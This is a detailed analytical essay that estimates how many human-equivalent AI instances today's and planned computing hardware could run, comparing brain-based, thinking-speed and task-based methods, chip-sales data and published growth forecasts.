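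Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated o3, a successor to o1, using 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the extra inference sometimes uses as much compute as a small training run. But users can use a thousand times the usual amount of compute on a hard proof and the usual amount on an email, so the number of copies that can run falls mostly for difficult work.

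Companies can also use long reasoning to train a model that then needs less of it. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It repeatedly searched through possible moves and trained its network to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days, it was rated 5,185 with search, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. If language models could learn this way, much of the ability would end up in the weights, and r would fall again. Ord says it is not at all clear whether this would work.

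After an AI first reaches a given level of ability, the cost of reaching that level also falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in April 2025. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

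If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a hundredfold loss in numbers would take two to three years to make up. That is probably optimistic for the number of instances, because some of the saving comes from lower chip prices, which don't let a given set of chips run more AIs. Epoch adds that smaller, cheaper models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

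Another objection is that an AI may use more compute per task only because the tasks are larger. An AI that does a day's work instead of an hour's will write more tokens, but a person would also take longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for measuring the cost of the AI's work as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. If that fraction stays constant, longer tasks don't reduce the number of human-equivalent workers. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but this is an informed guess, as its graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord disagrees. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes one of his essays as attributing most recent gains in reasoning to using much more compute every time the model runs.

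In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated what AI models cost to do software work that would take a human engineer an hour. The estimates are based on a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, showing how far various models get as they spend more money. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for the engineer. They cost far more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour.

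Going by those prices, a given amount of compute would run about nine times as many GPT-5 workers on the shorter tasks as on the longer ones, so a single value of r cannot describe both. Ord cautions that the data cover few models, and he suspects that the figures for OpenAI's models are several times too high. The figures also include a profit margin because they are prices, and all of these models are now at least a year old.

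### The day training ends

When training finishes, the company can run the new model on the chips that trained it. The formula describes this situation, and Ord considers the number of copies that could run at that moment important because it affects the size of the new model's immediate impact. The new model's population goes from almost nothing to its full size in the time it takes to load the weights.

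When a new model is ready, the total AI population jumps by less than the new model's population does. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips training a new model and 100,000 serving customers with the old one, and each chip can run 100 instances of either. On the day the new model is ready, the company could load it onto all 200,000 chips. The new model would go from almost no instances to 20 million, but the company's total would only double, from 10 million.

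Some copies also exist before training ends, because reinforcement learning uses many chips to run the model on practice tasks. A third of the chips in Licker and colleagues' transfer did this.

This jump can happen only once per training run, and the company may not want to do it, because using every training chip to serve customers would delay the next model. After the jump, further growth needs more chips or more efficient software. A company could quickly rent more chips with what its AIs earn, but unless those chips were idle, it would be taking them from another user. Growth in the world's AI population has to wait for factories to make more chips. Epoch estimates that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, which means it doubles about every seven months.

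### What does a new copy know?

A new copy has all the skills of the original, but it has no information about its particular job unless that job was in the training data. The uploaded human minds Hanson describes have the same problem.

The weights normally stay the same while a model works. An instance learns about its job only from its context, which is the text it has been given and has written so far. When it finishes, the context is lost unless somebody saves it.

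An instance's context is easy to save and pass to other copies. Processing it is also fast. Licker and colleagues' system took about 17 seconds to process 128,000 tokens, nearly 100,000 words, for a mid-sized model on four chips. Moving the KV cache from the machine that read the input to the one that wrote the answer added only about a third of a second. A company could therefore let one instance read all the files on a project and start many others from the same point. This resembles Shulman's idea of saving a worker's state at its freshest, though it covers only what fits in the context. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* describes a hypothetical AI that splits into ten copies to investigate different lines of thought, then reads all ten sets of results and splits again, sharing what it learns more completely than any human team can.

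Kimi K3's context is limited to a million tokens, about 750,000 words. An instance that wrote 35 tokens per second and kept everything would fill it in about eight hours, and would then have to discard or summarise some of its notes. The more each instance keeps in its context about its job, the fewer instances fit on a rack, as the figures for the rack showed.

Experience can also go into the weights through further training. LMSYS trained a small set of additional weights for Kimi K3, and in 12 hours its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 43 to 77 per cent. Every instance that loads those weights gets the improvement, whereas teaching an engineer a new skill improves only that engineer. But each answer in this competition is a single whole number, which a program can check instantly. Most of what people learn in a job, such as which supplier often delivers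 late, doesn't come with a score, and an employer might get only a few examples of it in a year.

Some people think this gap is the main obstacle to AI doing long jobs. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI agent's cost per successful result rises exponentially with the length of the task, while a human's rises in proportion to it. An agent with an even chance of getting through each hour without a mistake that ruins the job would complete an eight-hour job once in 256 attempts. The post concludes that cheaper compute would hardly help, and that agents need a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning while they work. Some people expect that breakthrough to take 5 to 20 years.

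The author later published an updated version after a comment from Ord. The calculation leaves out checking work before it is finished, which human organisations do all the time. If a person or another instance could reliably spot any mistake at the end of each hour and restart the agent from the last good point, each hour of work would take two attempts on average, and the eight-hour job would take about 16 hours of running.

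## How many human-equivalent AIs could today's compute run?

The AI chips that companies had installed by the end of 2025 could do the work of between a few million and a few billion people, on tasks that AI can do. The range is wide mainly because researchers disagree about how much computing, or how many tokens, equals a day of human work. They know the number of chips to within a factor of about two.

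### Three ways to count a worker

The oldest method divides the available compute by an estimate of the compute needed to imitate a human brain. The usual estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

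Carlsmith compared estimates made by different methods and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

If the brain's computation is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 matches one brain. The chip can run 24 hours a day while a person works eight, so it counts as three workers. At 10^17 FLOP/s, matching one brain would take 100 H100s. The brain method doesn't account for how good existing AI is, so it gives the same estimate for a company with an excellent model as for one with no model.

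A newer method compares the tokens an AI writes with the words that pass through a person's head. In an October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, which is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, in eight hours. An AI that writes 2.4 million tokens in a day would then count as ten workers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed 100 tokens per minute for a person's internal monologue, which would make the same AI count as 50 workers.

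This method assumes that a token of AI text accomplishes as much as a token's worth of human thought, which may not be true. Reasoning models often write pages of working to reach an answer that a person sees at a glance. But GPT-5 can translate a document using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill.

Counting by tasks avoids this problem. METR has timed skilled people on software tasks, such as debugging a program, so researchers can compare those times with the number of tokens an AI uses on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

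Multiplying by eight assumes that a day's work can be split into hour-long tasks. That assumption is probably generous, because Ord's price estimates show GPT-5 costing more per hour of human work on longer tasks.

### Estimates from training compute

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many instances of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the chips that had trained it. He assumed training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and lasted 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, they could generate 3 million tokens per second. He allowed each instance 10 tokens per second, slightly faster than Epoch's figure for human thought, and got 300,000 instances.

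Davidson expected 3 million instances for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. He assumed that each generation would have ten times as many weights and train on ten times as much data, so training compute would grow as the square of the compute per token.

Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on how the compute needed per token changes. Suppose a company in 2030 trains a model over 100 days on 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. Its chips perform 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table assumes that a worker produces 10 words, or 13.3 tokens, per second, and starts from Davidson's figure for the compute needed per GPT-4 token.

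| How the compute per token changes from GPT-4 | Tokens per second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises ten-thousandfold, as fast as training compute | 2.3 million | 170,000 |
| Rises a hundredfold, as Davidson assumed | 230 million | 17 million |
| Does not change | 23 billion | 1.7 billion |

The brain method gives 23 million workers for the same chips. Other defensible inputs give a wider range of estimates. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needed more compute per token relative to its training compute than GPT-4 did. If the 2030 model had GPT-3's ratio, the same chips could run only about 8,000 workers. OpenAI was probably serving about 9 million tokens per second in 2024, and if that rate grew in proportion to training compute, it would equal the output of about 6 billion workers by 2030.

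Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the cost of a token would stay about the same, because GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at release. He expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after companies built AI that could do any remote job. So far he has been roughly right about token costs. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 takes between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token, which is less than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

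Longer reasoning lowers this estimate. If an AI needs a thousand tokens for every token's worth of human thought, the table's 1.7 billion workers would fall to 1.7 million.

These figures count only the chips used in one training run. A company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid almost everyone else for rented chips. If several companies had such AI and bid against each other, the chips would still end up running capable AI. Governments might limit this by keeping the weights on secure machines. Otherwise, the world's chip stock gives a better upper limit on the AI population than one company's training cluster.

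### OpenAI's seven million workers

Epoch AI based its October 2025 estimate on what OpenAI already had and served, so it did not need to forecast future models. It first estimated, in two ways, how many tokens GPT-5 generated each day.

One estimate, by Epoch, started from OpenAI's chips. Using press reports, Epoch put the company's total compute at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with about 44 per cent of it, or 480,000, running models for users and the rest going to training and experiments. At their rated 8-bit speed, 480,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. But Epoch assumed that chips serving GPT-5 reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, and settled on about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens.

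Epoch's other estimate started from the number of messages users send. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch projected about 4 billion a day by September. It assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, which gave 20 trillion tokens a day. The assumed message length is a weak point, since 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, which is very long for a chat reply unless it includes the model's reasoning.

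Mixing the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI thought this was in the right range because Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day. That support is weaker than it looks, because Epoch later judged that Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write, and models read far more than they write.

The second step was to divide by the number of tokens in a human workday. The table shows the results of all three methods for the same OpenAI chips.

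| Method | One human workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens used on METR tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch combined the two token methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers. Its 90 per cent interval is 400,000 to 300 million, a 750-fold range. The median is close to the middle of the range from METR tasks and about a tenth of the estimate based on thinking speed. For comparison, the world's largest employer has about 2.1 million staff.

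By the brain method, 10^25 FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 brains around the clock, a seventieth of 7 million. That is equivalent to about 350,000 workers if each works eight hours a day. Part of the gap comes from the brain estimate, which could easily be ten or a hundred times too high or too low. Words may also capture only a small part of what a brain does in a day, because a person doing a job also sees, moves and remembers, and a language model writing at thinking speed does none of the computing for that.

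Ord's prices imply fewer workers than Epoch's median estimate. Epoch calculated that an hour of human software work would cost $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. Ord put the GPT-5 cost at $13 to $120, depending on the length of the task. If all of that went on output tokens at $10 per million, a workday would take 10 to 96 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would supply only about 200,000 to 1.8 million workers. Ord cautions that his prices may be several times too high, and some of the spending would be on input tokens. Epoch's median still seems more likely to be too high than too low for tasks longer than an hour.

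### How many chips are there?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to 8 January 2026 and reports that the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, gives a higher total than the January estimate, with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It puts sales up to the end of September at about 16 million, which would agree with the January total if that total leaves out the last quarter.

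Chips take time to install. If companies need three months to get a new chip running, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. If they need six months, the number was about 12 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by the 8-bit operations per second that their manufacturers list, but real performance often differs. The data also cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and do not subtract retired chips. The high end of Epoch's estimate for an individual chip is usually about twice the low end. Nvidia's figures are the most reliable and Amazon's the least.

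By the brain method, 16 million H100-equivalents operating at full speed could run 16 million brains, equivalent to 48 million people working eight-hour days. Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives between 480,000 and 4.8 billion workers. The choice of precision can also double the answer, because an H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit.

The leading AI developers use less than half of the operating compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

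| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers, and other kinds of AI, including the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

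Epoch's estimate for OpenAI works out to about 15 workers per H100-equivalent running GPT-5. If all five developers used 44 per cent of their chips for inference and ran as many workers per chip, they could together run about 39 million workers. Epoch's interval gives a range of about 2 million to 1.7 billion.

These totals are already out of date. Epoch AI expected the world's compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which implies that manufacturers had sold roughly 35 to 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of September. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter. That is more compute than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

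### What could those chips produce?

In the same May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated worldwide output for Kimi K2.6 by multiplying the output of one rack by the number sold. About 27,000 racks of GB200 chips and 21,000 of the newer GB300s had been sold, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Together they hold about 3.4 million chips.

If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second on requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. The number of workers in the table is each rate multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day and divided by the tokens in a human workday.

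| Input per request | Tokens per day | Workers, by thinking speed | Workers, by METR tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,730 trillion | 7.2 billion | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 518 trillion | 2.2 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 43 trillion | 180 million | 5 to 54 million |

The first row is the least useful for comparing AI with workers, because inputs of 8,000 tokens are typical of chatbot questions. An AI agent that works on a job for an hour builds up a longer context of files, instructions and notes. The second row is closer to this, as it uses 25,000 tokens, the average for coding agents. Epoch included the 128,000-token row because coding sessions can run to several hundred thousand tokens.

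The figure for 128,000 tokens may be too low. Epoch treats each request as a fresh start, so the chips have to process all 128,000 input tokens to generate 1,000. A real agent takes many steps in a row, and most of its context stays the same from one step to the next. If the system keeps the KV cache from the previous step, the chips need to process only the new tokens. Longer contexts would still lower output because the cache is larger.

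The estimate also assumes that all the chips run one model without pause, with no training or experiments and no drop in demand at night. OpenAI used only about 44 per cent of its compute for inference, so a realistic figure for the same chips might be less than half as large.

Kimi K2.6, an open model whose weights anyone can download, was not the best model available even in May. Epoch AI scored it at 152 on its index of AI capability, close to GPT-5 and 8 points behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Epoch AI has since scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166.

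Better models probably take more compute to run. OpenAI charges about 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6. If half of OpenAI's price is profit, as Epoch guesses, and Moonshot charges close to its costs, then GPT-5.5 takes nearly four times as much compute per token. The same chips could then run about a quarter as many instances of GPT-5.5, though each might need fewer tokens per task.

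Two adjustments would raise the estimate. The Blackwell chips make up only about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, so counting every chip would multiply the estimated output by up to 2.5. If inference capacity has kept growing at Epoch's estimated rate of 3.4-fold a year, it is now about 2.5 times what it was at the end of 2025.

These corrections partly cancel, and multiplying them together gives about 0.7, or 0.3 without the other chips. That would leave roughly 1.5 to 40 million workers on long-context work, using a model about as good as GPT-5.5. Each correction is rough, and the result still depends on how many tokens a day of human work takes.

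### A check from a benchmark

A test of real machines gives some support to the middle row of the table. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many coding agents a system can run at once. The company recorded agents fixing problems in public code, and its benchmark replays these sessions on the system, including the pauses while an agent runs a program and waits for the result. The benchmark adds agents until they run too slowly or wait too long for a response. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens.

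NVIDIA reports that one GB300 chip could run 57.5 agents at once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, when each agent had to get at least 30 tokens per second on most requests. An H200, from the generation before Blackwell, could run 1.4.

If all 3.4 million Blackwell chips matched the GB300, they could run about 195 million agents. At 30 tokens per second each, that is 5.9 billion tokens per second, close to Epoch's figure of 6 billion for inputs of similar length.

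The close match is partly luck. GB200 chips are slower than GB300s, the agents spend some time waiting for other programs, and the model is different. Nvidia also submitted the settings for its own newest machines, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warns that better settings could raise the H200's score. The required speed for the slowest tier also differs, at 20 tokens per second on Artificial Analysis's page and 30 on Nvidia's.

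By these estimates, one AI instance can count as more or less than one human worker. An agent writing 30 tokens per second without a break writes about 2.6 million tokens a day. It counts as 11 workers by thinking speed, but as anything from a third of a worker to three workers by METR tasks. The 195 million agents would therefore amount to about 2.1 billion workers by thinking speed, or 63 to 630 million by METR tasks.

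Nvidia's figures imply about 16 watts of chip power per agent, a little less than a human brain uses. Cooling, networks and the rest of the data centre would add considerably to that.

### How many AIs are working now?

The number of AIs people actually run, unlike the number the chips could run, depends on what people want AI to do, what they will pay, and how much of the hardware they keep for other purposes.

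No one counts running AIs directly, so the best worldwide evidence is the number of tokens they process. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that all providers together process about 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or 5 billion per second. Most of these are read rather than written. For Google, Epoch assumes eight tokens read for every one written. If that ratio held everywhere, the world's AIs would write about 560 million tokens per second, which would equal the output of about 200 million human workers when converted by thinking speed, or 6 to 60 million when converted by METR tasks.

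However, these AIs can't easily be counted as workers. Many of the tokens are summaries of search results, which often come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6 and don't replace someone the reader would have hired. Exponential View's count also depends on what companies choose to disclose.

Figures for individual employers are easier to interpret. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. By the METR-task method, that is equivalent to between an eighth of an AI worker and slightly more than one per employee. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, equivalent to between 0.6 and 6 AI workers.

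Anthropic has published a count of the agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 were running at any given time as of August 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000. Epoch AI guessed in October 2025 that all the leading AI companies together employed about 10,000 people, so Anthropic now has more agents running on one platform than the estimated staff of all those companies combined.

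At 57.5 agents per chip, 30,000 agents would fit on about 520 GB300s, or just over seven racks. Anthropic's models may well need more compute than DeepSeek's, but even if they need twenty times as much, the agents would use only about 2 per cent of the compute that Epoch estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The figure of 30,000 leaves out instances run by everyone else who uses Claude, including customers, who probably account for many more.

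Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much work each agent does. Raj says the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If those all came from the 30,000 agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. Agents that write code often wait for tests to finish, so some may be using hardly any compute at a given moment.

If each of the 30,000 AIs wrote 30 tokens per second all day, together they would do the work of 10,000 to 97,000 people by the METR-task method. The true figure is probably lower because the AIs spend some of that time waiting.

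### Work that the count leaves out

Epoch AI says the 7 million AI workers in its estimate could not replace 7 million employees, because AI still cannot do many tasks that people can, however much compute it uses.

Anthropic's figures indicate how large that remainder is at one company. According to Raj, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading meant that Claude could do most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervised. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least close collaboration between Claude and a person. Claude did not work fully on its own in any of the areas measured, so every agent's output still depended on some human time. Anthropic also relied on its own models to rate the work.

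The conversion also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear finish, where an AI can often test whether its program works. Applying the 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day from those tasks to the work of a lawyer or a nurse would be a guess.

Counting only tasks that people can do can also understate AI's usefulness. An AI might read every paper on a disease in an afternoon or check a million lines of code overnight, and a calculation based on human hours doesn't easily account for work that no person would attempt. Epoch AI therefore suggests that, as AI learns to do more of what people do, the number of human-equivalent AI workers will become something like a lower limit on AI's economic effect.

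## How fast could that number grow on planned compute?

The number of AI workers rises when companies buy more chips, when new chips run models faster, when better software gets the same work out of less computing, and when companies move chips from training to inference. It falls when each task takes more compute. These effects multiply, so the yearly growth factor for the number of workers is

g = chips × hardware × software × share / compute per task

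where each term is the factor by which that quantity changes in a year. Suppose the supply of chips, measured by arithmetic speed, grows 2.6-fold, and better memory and connections let each unit of that speed do 1.77 times as much inference. If nothing else changes, the number of workers grows 4.6-fold. If each task also takes twice as much compute, it grows only 2.3-fold.

### Chips and what they can run

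The first two numbers in that example are real. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of findings that runs to November 2026, reports that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter through chip sales is doubling every nine months. These additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

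Total AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so manufacturers sold about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, they would reach 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The total would then reach 53 million and 137 million, growing 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total's growth would settle at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found faster growth since 2022, about 3.3-fold a year.

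Capacity for running agents has grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute has grown 2.6-fold. Agents work with long contexts, so they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and memory speed has improved more than arithmetic speed in newer chips. Epoch's new index of inference performance includes memory and the connections between chips as well as FLOP/s.

The extra gain from memory can't continue forever. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, and argued that the slower of the two would limit growth in the long run.

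The table converts these rates into doubling times and compares them with human growth. The last column shows how long it would take to reach 8 billion at each rate, starting from Epoch's estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 7 million people in late 2025.

| What grows | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | From 7 million to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, 2026 | 1.0083 | 84 years | 850 years |
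| People, at the Hutterites' fastest | 1.04 | 18 years | 180 years |
| Raw AI compute | 2.6 | 8.7 months | 7.4 years |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, below | 25 | 2.6 months | 2.2 years |

The last column is a calculation rather than a forecast, because it assumes ten doublings in a row and nobody has shown that any of the AI rates can last that long. The starting figure is also very uncertain. At 4.6-fold growth a year, Epoch's low estimate of 400,000 workers would reach 8 billion in 6.5 years, and its high estimate of 300 million would reach it in 2.2 years. The 750-fold gap between the two estimates therefore changes the date by a little over four years.

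Moving chips from training to inference adds to growth only once. OpenAI already uses 44 per cent of its compute to run models, so switching the rest would let it run at most 2.3 times as many AIs, the same increase as about half a year of growth at 4.6-fold a year. A company's share of the world's chips can't keep rising either. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two largest developers have 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow theirs a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Their compute could then hardly grow faster than the world's chip supply.

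### Growth of 25-fold a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the highest of the well-known growth estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They estimate that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year, because the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year.

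Their evidence for the tenfold figure is mostly about prices. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, a million tokens cost $20. Less than three years later, a model that was faster and scored better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. They also use a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model at an ability level companies have already reached. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, and it has been growing more than tenfold a year.

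The estimate holds ability constant, so it gives the growth in the number of AIs as good as last year's best. Companies usually want this year's best, which costs more to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for simplicity that all the progress in training goes into running more AIs, but they argue that using some of it to make AIs smarter would be worth even more. The estimate is a reasonable measure of research effort, but not of how many AIs would actually be running.

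There is also some double counting, because part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, which the growth in compute already includes. Dividing spending by the cost per worker avoids this. The largest cloud companies' spending on data centres and equipment is growing about 70 per cent a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, the number of AIs at that level would grow 8.5- to 17-fold a year. This range is still uncertain, since Epoch AI also reports falls of between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance chosen.

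MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the 25-fold growth with human research effort, which grows about 4 per cent a year, and conclude that AI effort is growing more than 500 times as fast. Critics object that this counts yearly improvements in hardware and software as growth in AI effort but not in human effort, even though people also do more research when they have faster computers and better programs, including AI. If better tools raised each person's output by 50 per cent a year, human research effort would grow 56 per cent a year, and AI effort would be growing about 43 times as fast instead of 600.

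The objection means the ratio of 500 to one is not a useful number to quote, but it weakens the argument only a little. AI effort would still double every two and a half months, and better tools don't create new people. If the tool is an AI that does part of the research itself, its work is already in the AI total, so adding it to the human side would count it twice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower growth over a whole decade. They guess 12-fold a year or more if AI research does not speed up its own progress. Their conservative case is fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, assuming power shortages have stopped training runs from getting larger. They imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers and about 10 million human ones. The AIs would then catch up in 17 months at 25-fold a year, or in just under three years at fivefold.

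### How the forecasts have fared

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of about 100 million human-equivalent researchers depends on automating AI research, not every job. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, he thought a few more years of compute growth would be enough to run that many. The abstract for a talk he gave that September, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), refers to "hundreds of millions". He assumed that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), and that AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

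Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked his essay's predictions on 21 May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on track, while the US government had done little of what he recommended. His figure of 100 million is still untested because it assumes an AI that can do a researcher's whole job.

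*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is more detailed and so easier to check. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean expected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch's figures for the end of 2025 are 20 million sold and about 16 million operating, and sales since then suggest that the 2026 forecast may be too low. Revenue has also grown faster than he expected. He forecast that the leading company would take in $45 billion during 2026, and by May Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly close to that, after tripling in the first quarter.

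Dean's forecast of AI numbers rests on much weaker evidence than his chip forecast. He assumes that by late 2027 one company has 15 million H100-equivalents and uses 6 per cent of them to run AI researchers. His summary gives about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, but his detailed table gives 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens per second. The table's figures amount to 22 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 93 million workers by thinking speed, or 3 to 28 million by the number of tokens AI uses on METR's tasks. The forecast also assumes, with no evidence so far that could confirm or refute it, that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming vastly more able than human researchers.

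Dean also shows how much output a company gives up when it makes each AI faster. He imagines 1,000 specialised chips, each with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but together they write only about a fifteenth as many tokens, because each loaded set of weights serves only ten copies instead of hundreds.

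Dario Amodei expects that companies could run millions of instances of an AI model on the clusters they will have by about 2027, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

Leading developers could easily run millions of instances. At the rate Nvidia reported for DeepSeek's model, a million agents would need about 17,400 GB300 chips, a small share of what any of these developers has. How fast the agents would work is harder to judge. By Epoch's figure, a person thinks at about 8 tokens per second, so ten times human speed is 83 tokens per second and a hundred times is 833. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do software work that takes a person an hour. To match a person's pace on such tasks, it would have to write 28 to 278 tokens per second,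 and most customers get about 35. Today's models therefore work at between an eighth of human speed and slightly above it, unless they split up the task. Waiting for slow programs and people would reduce Amodei's figure further, as he acknowledges.

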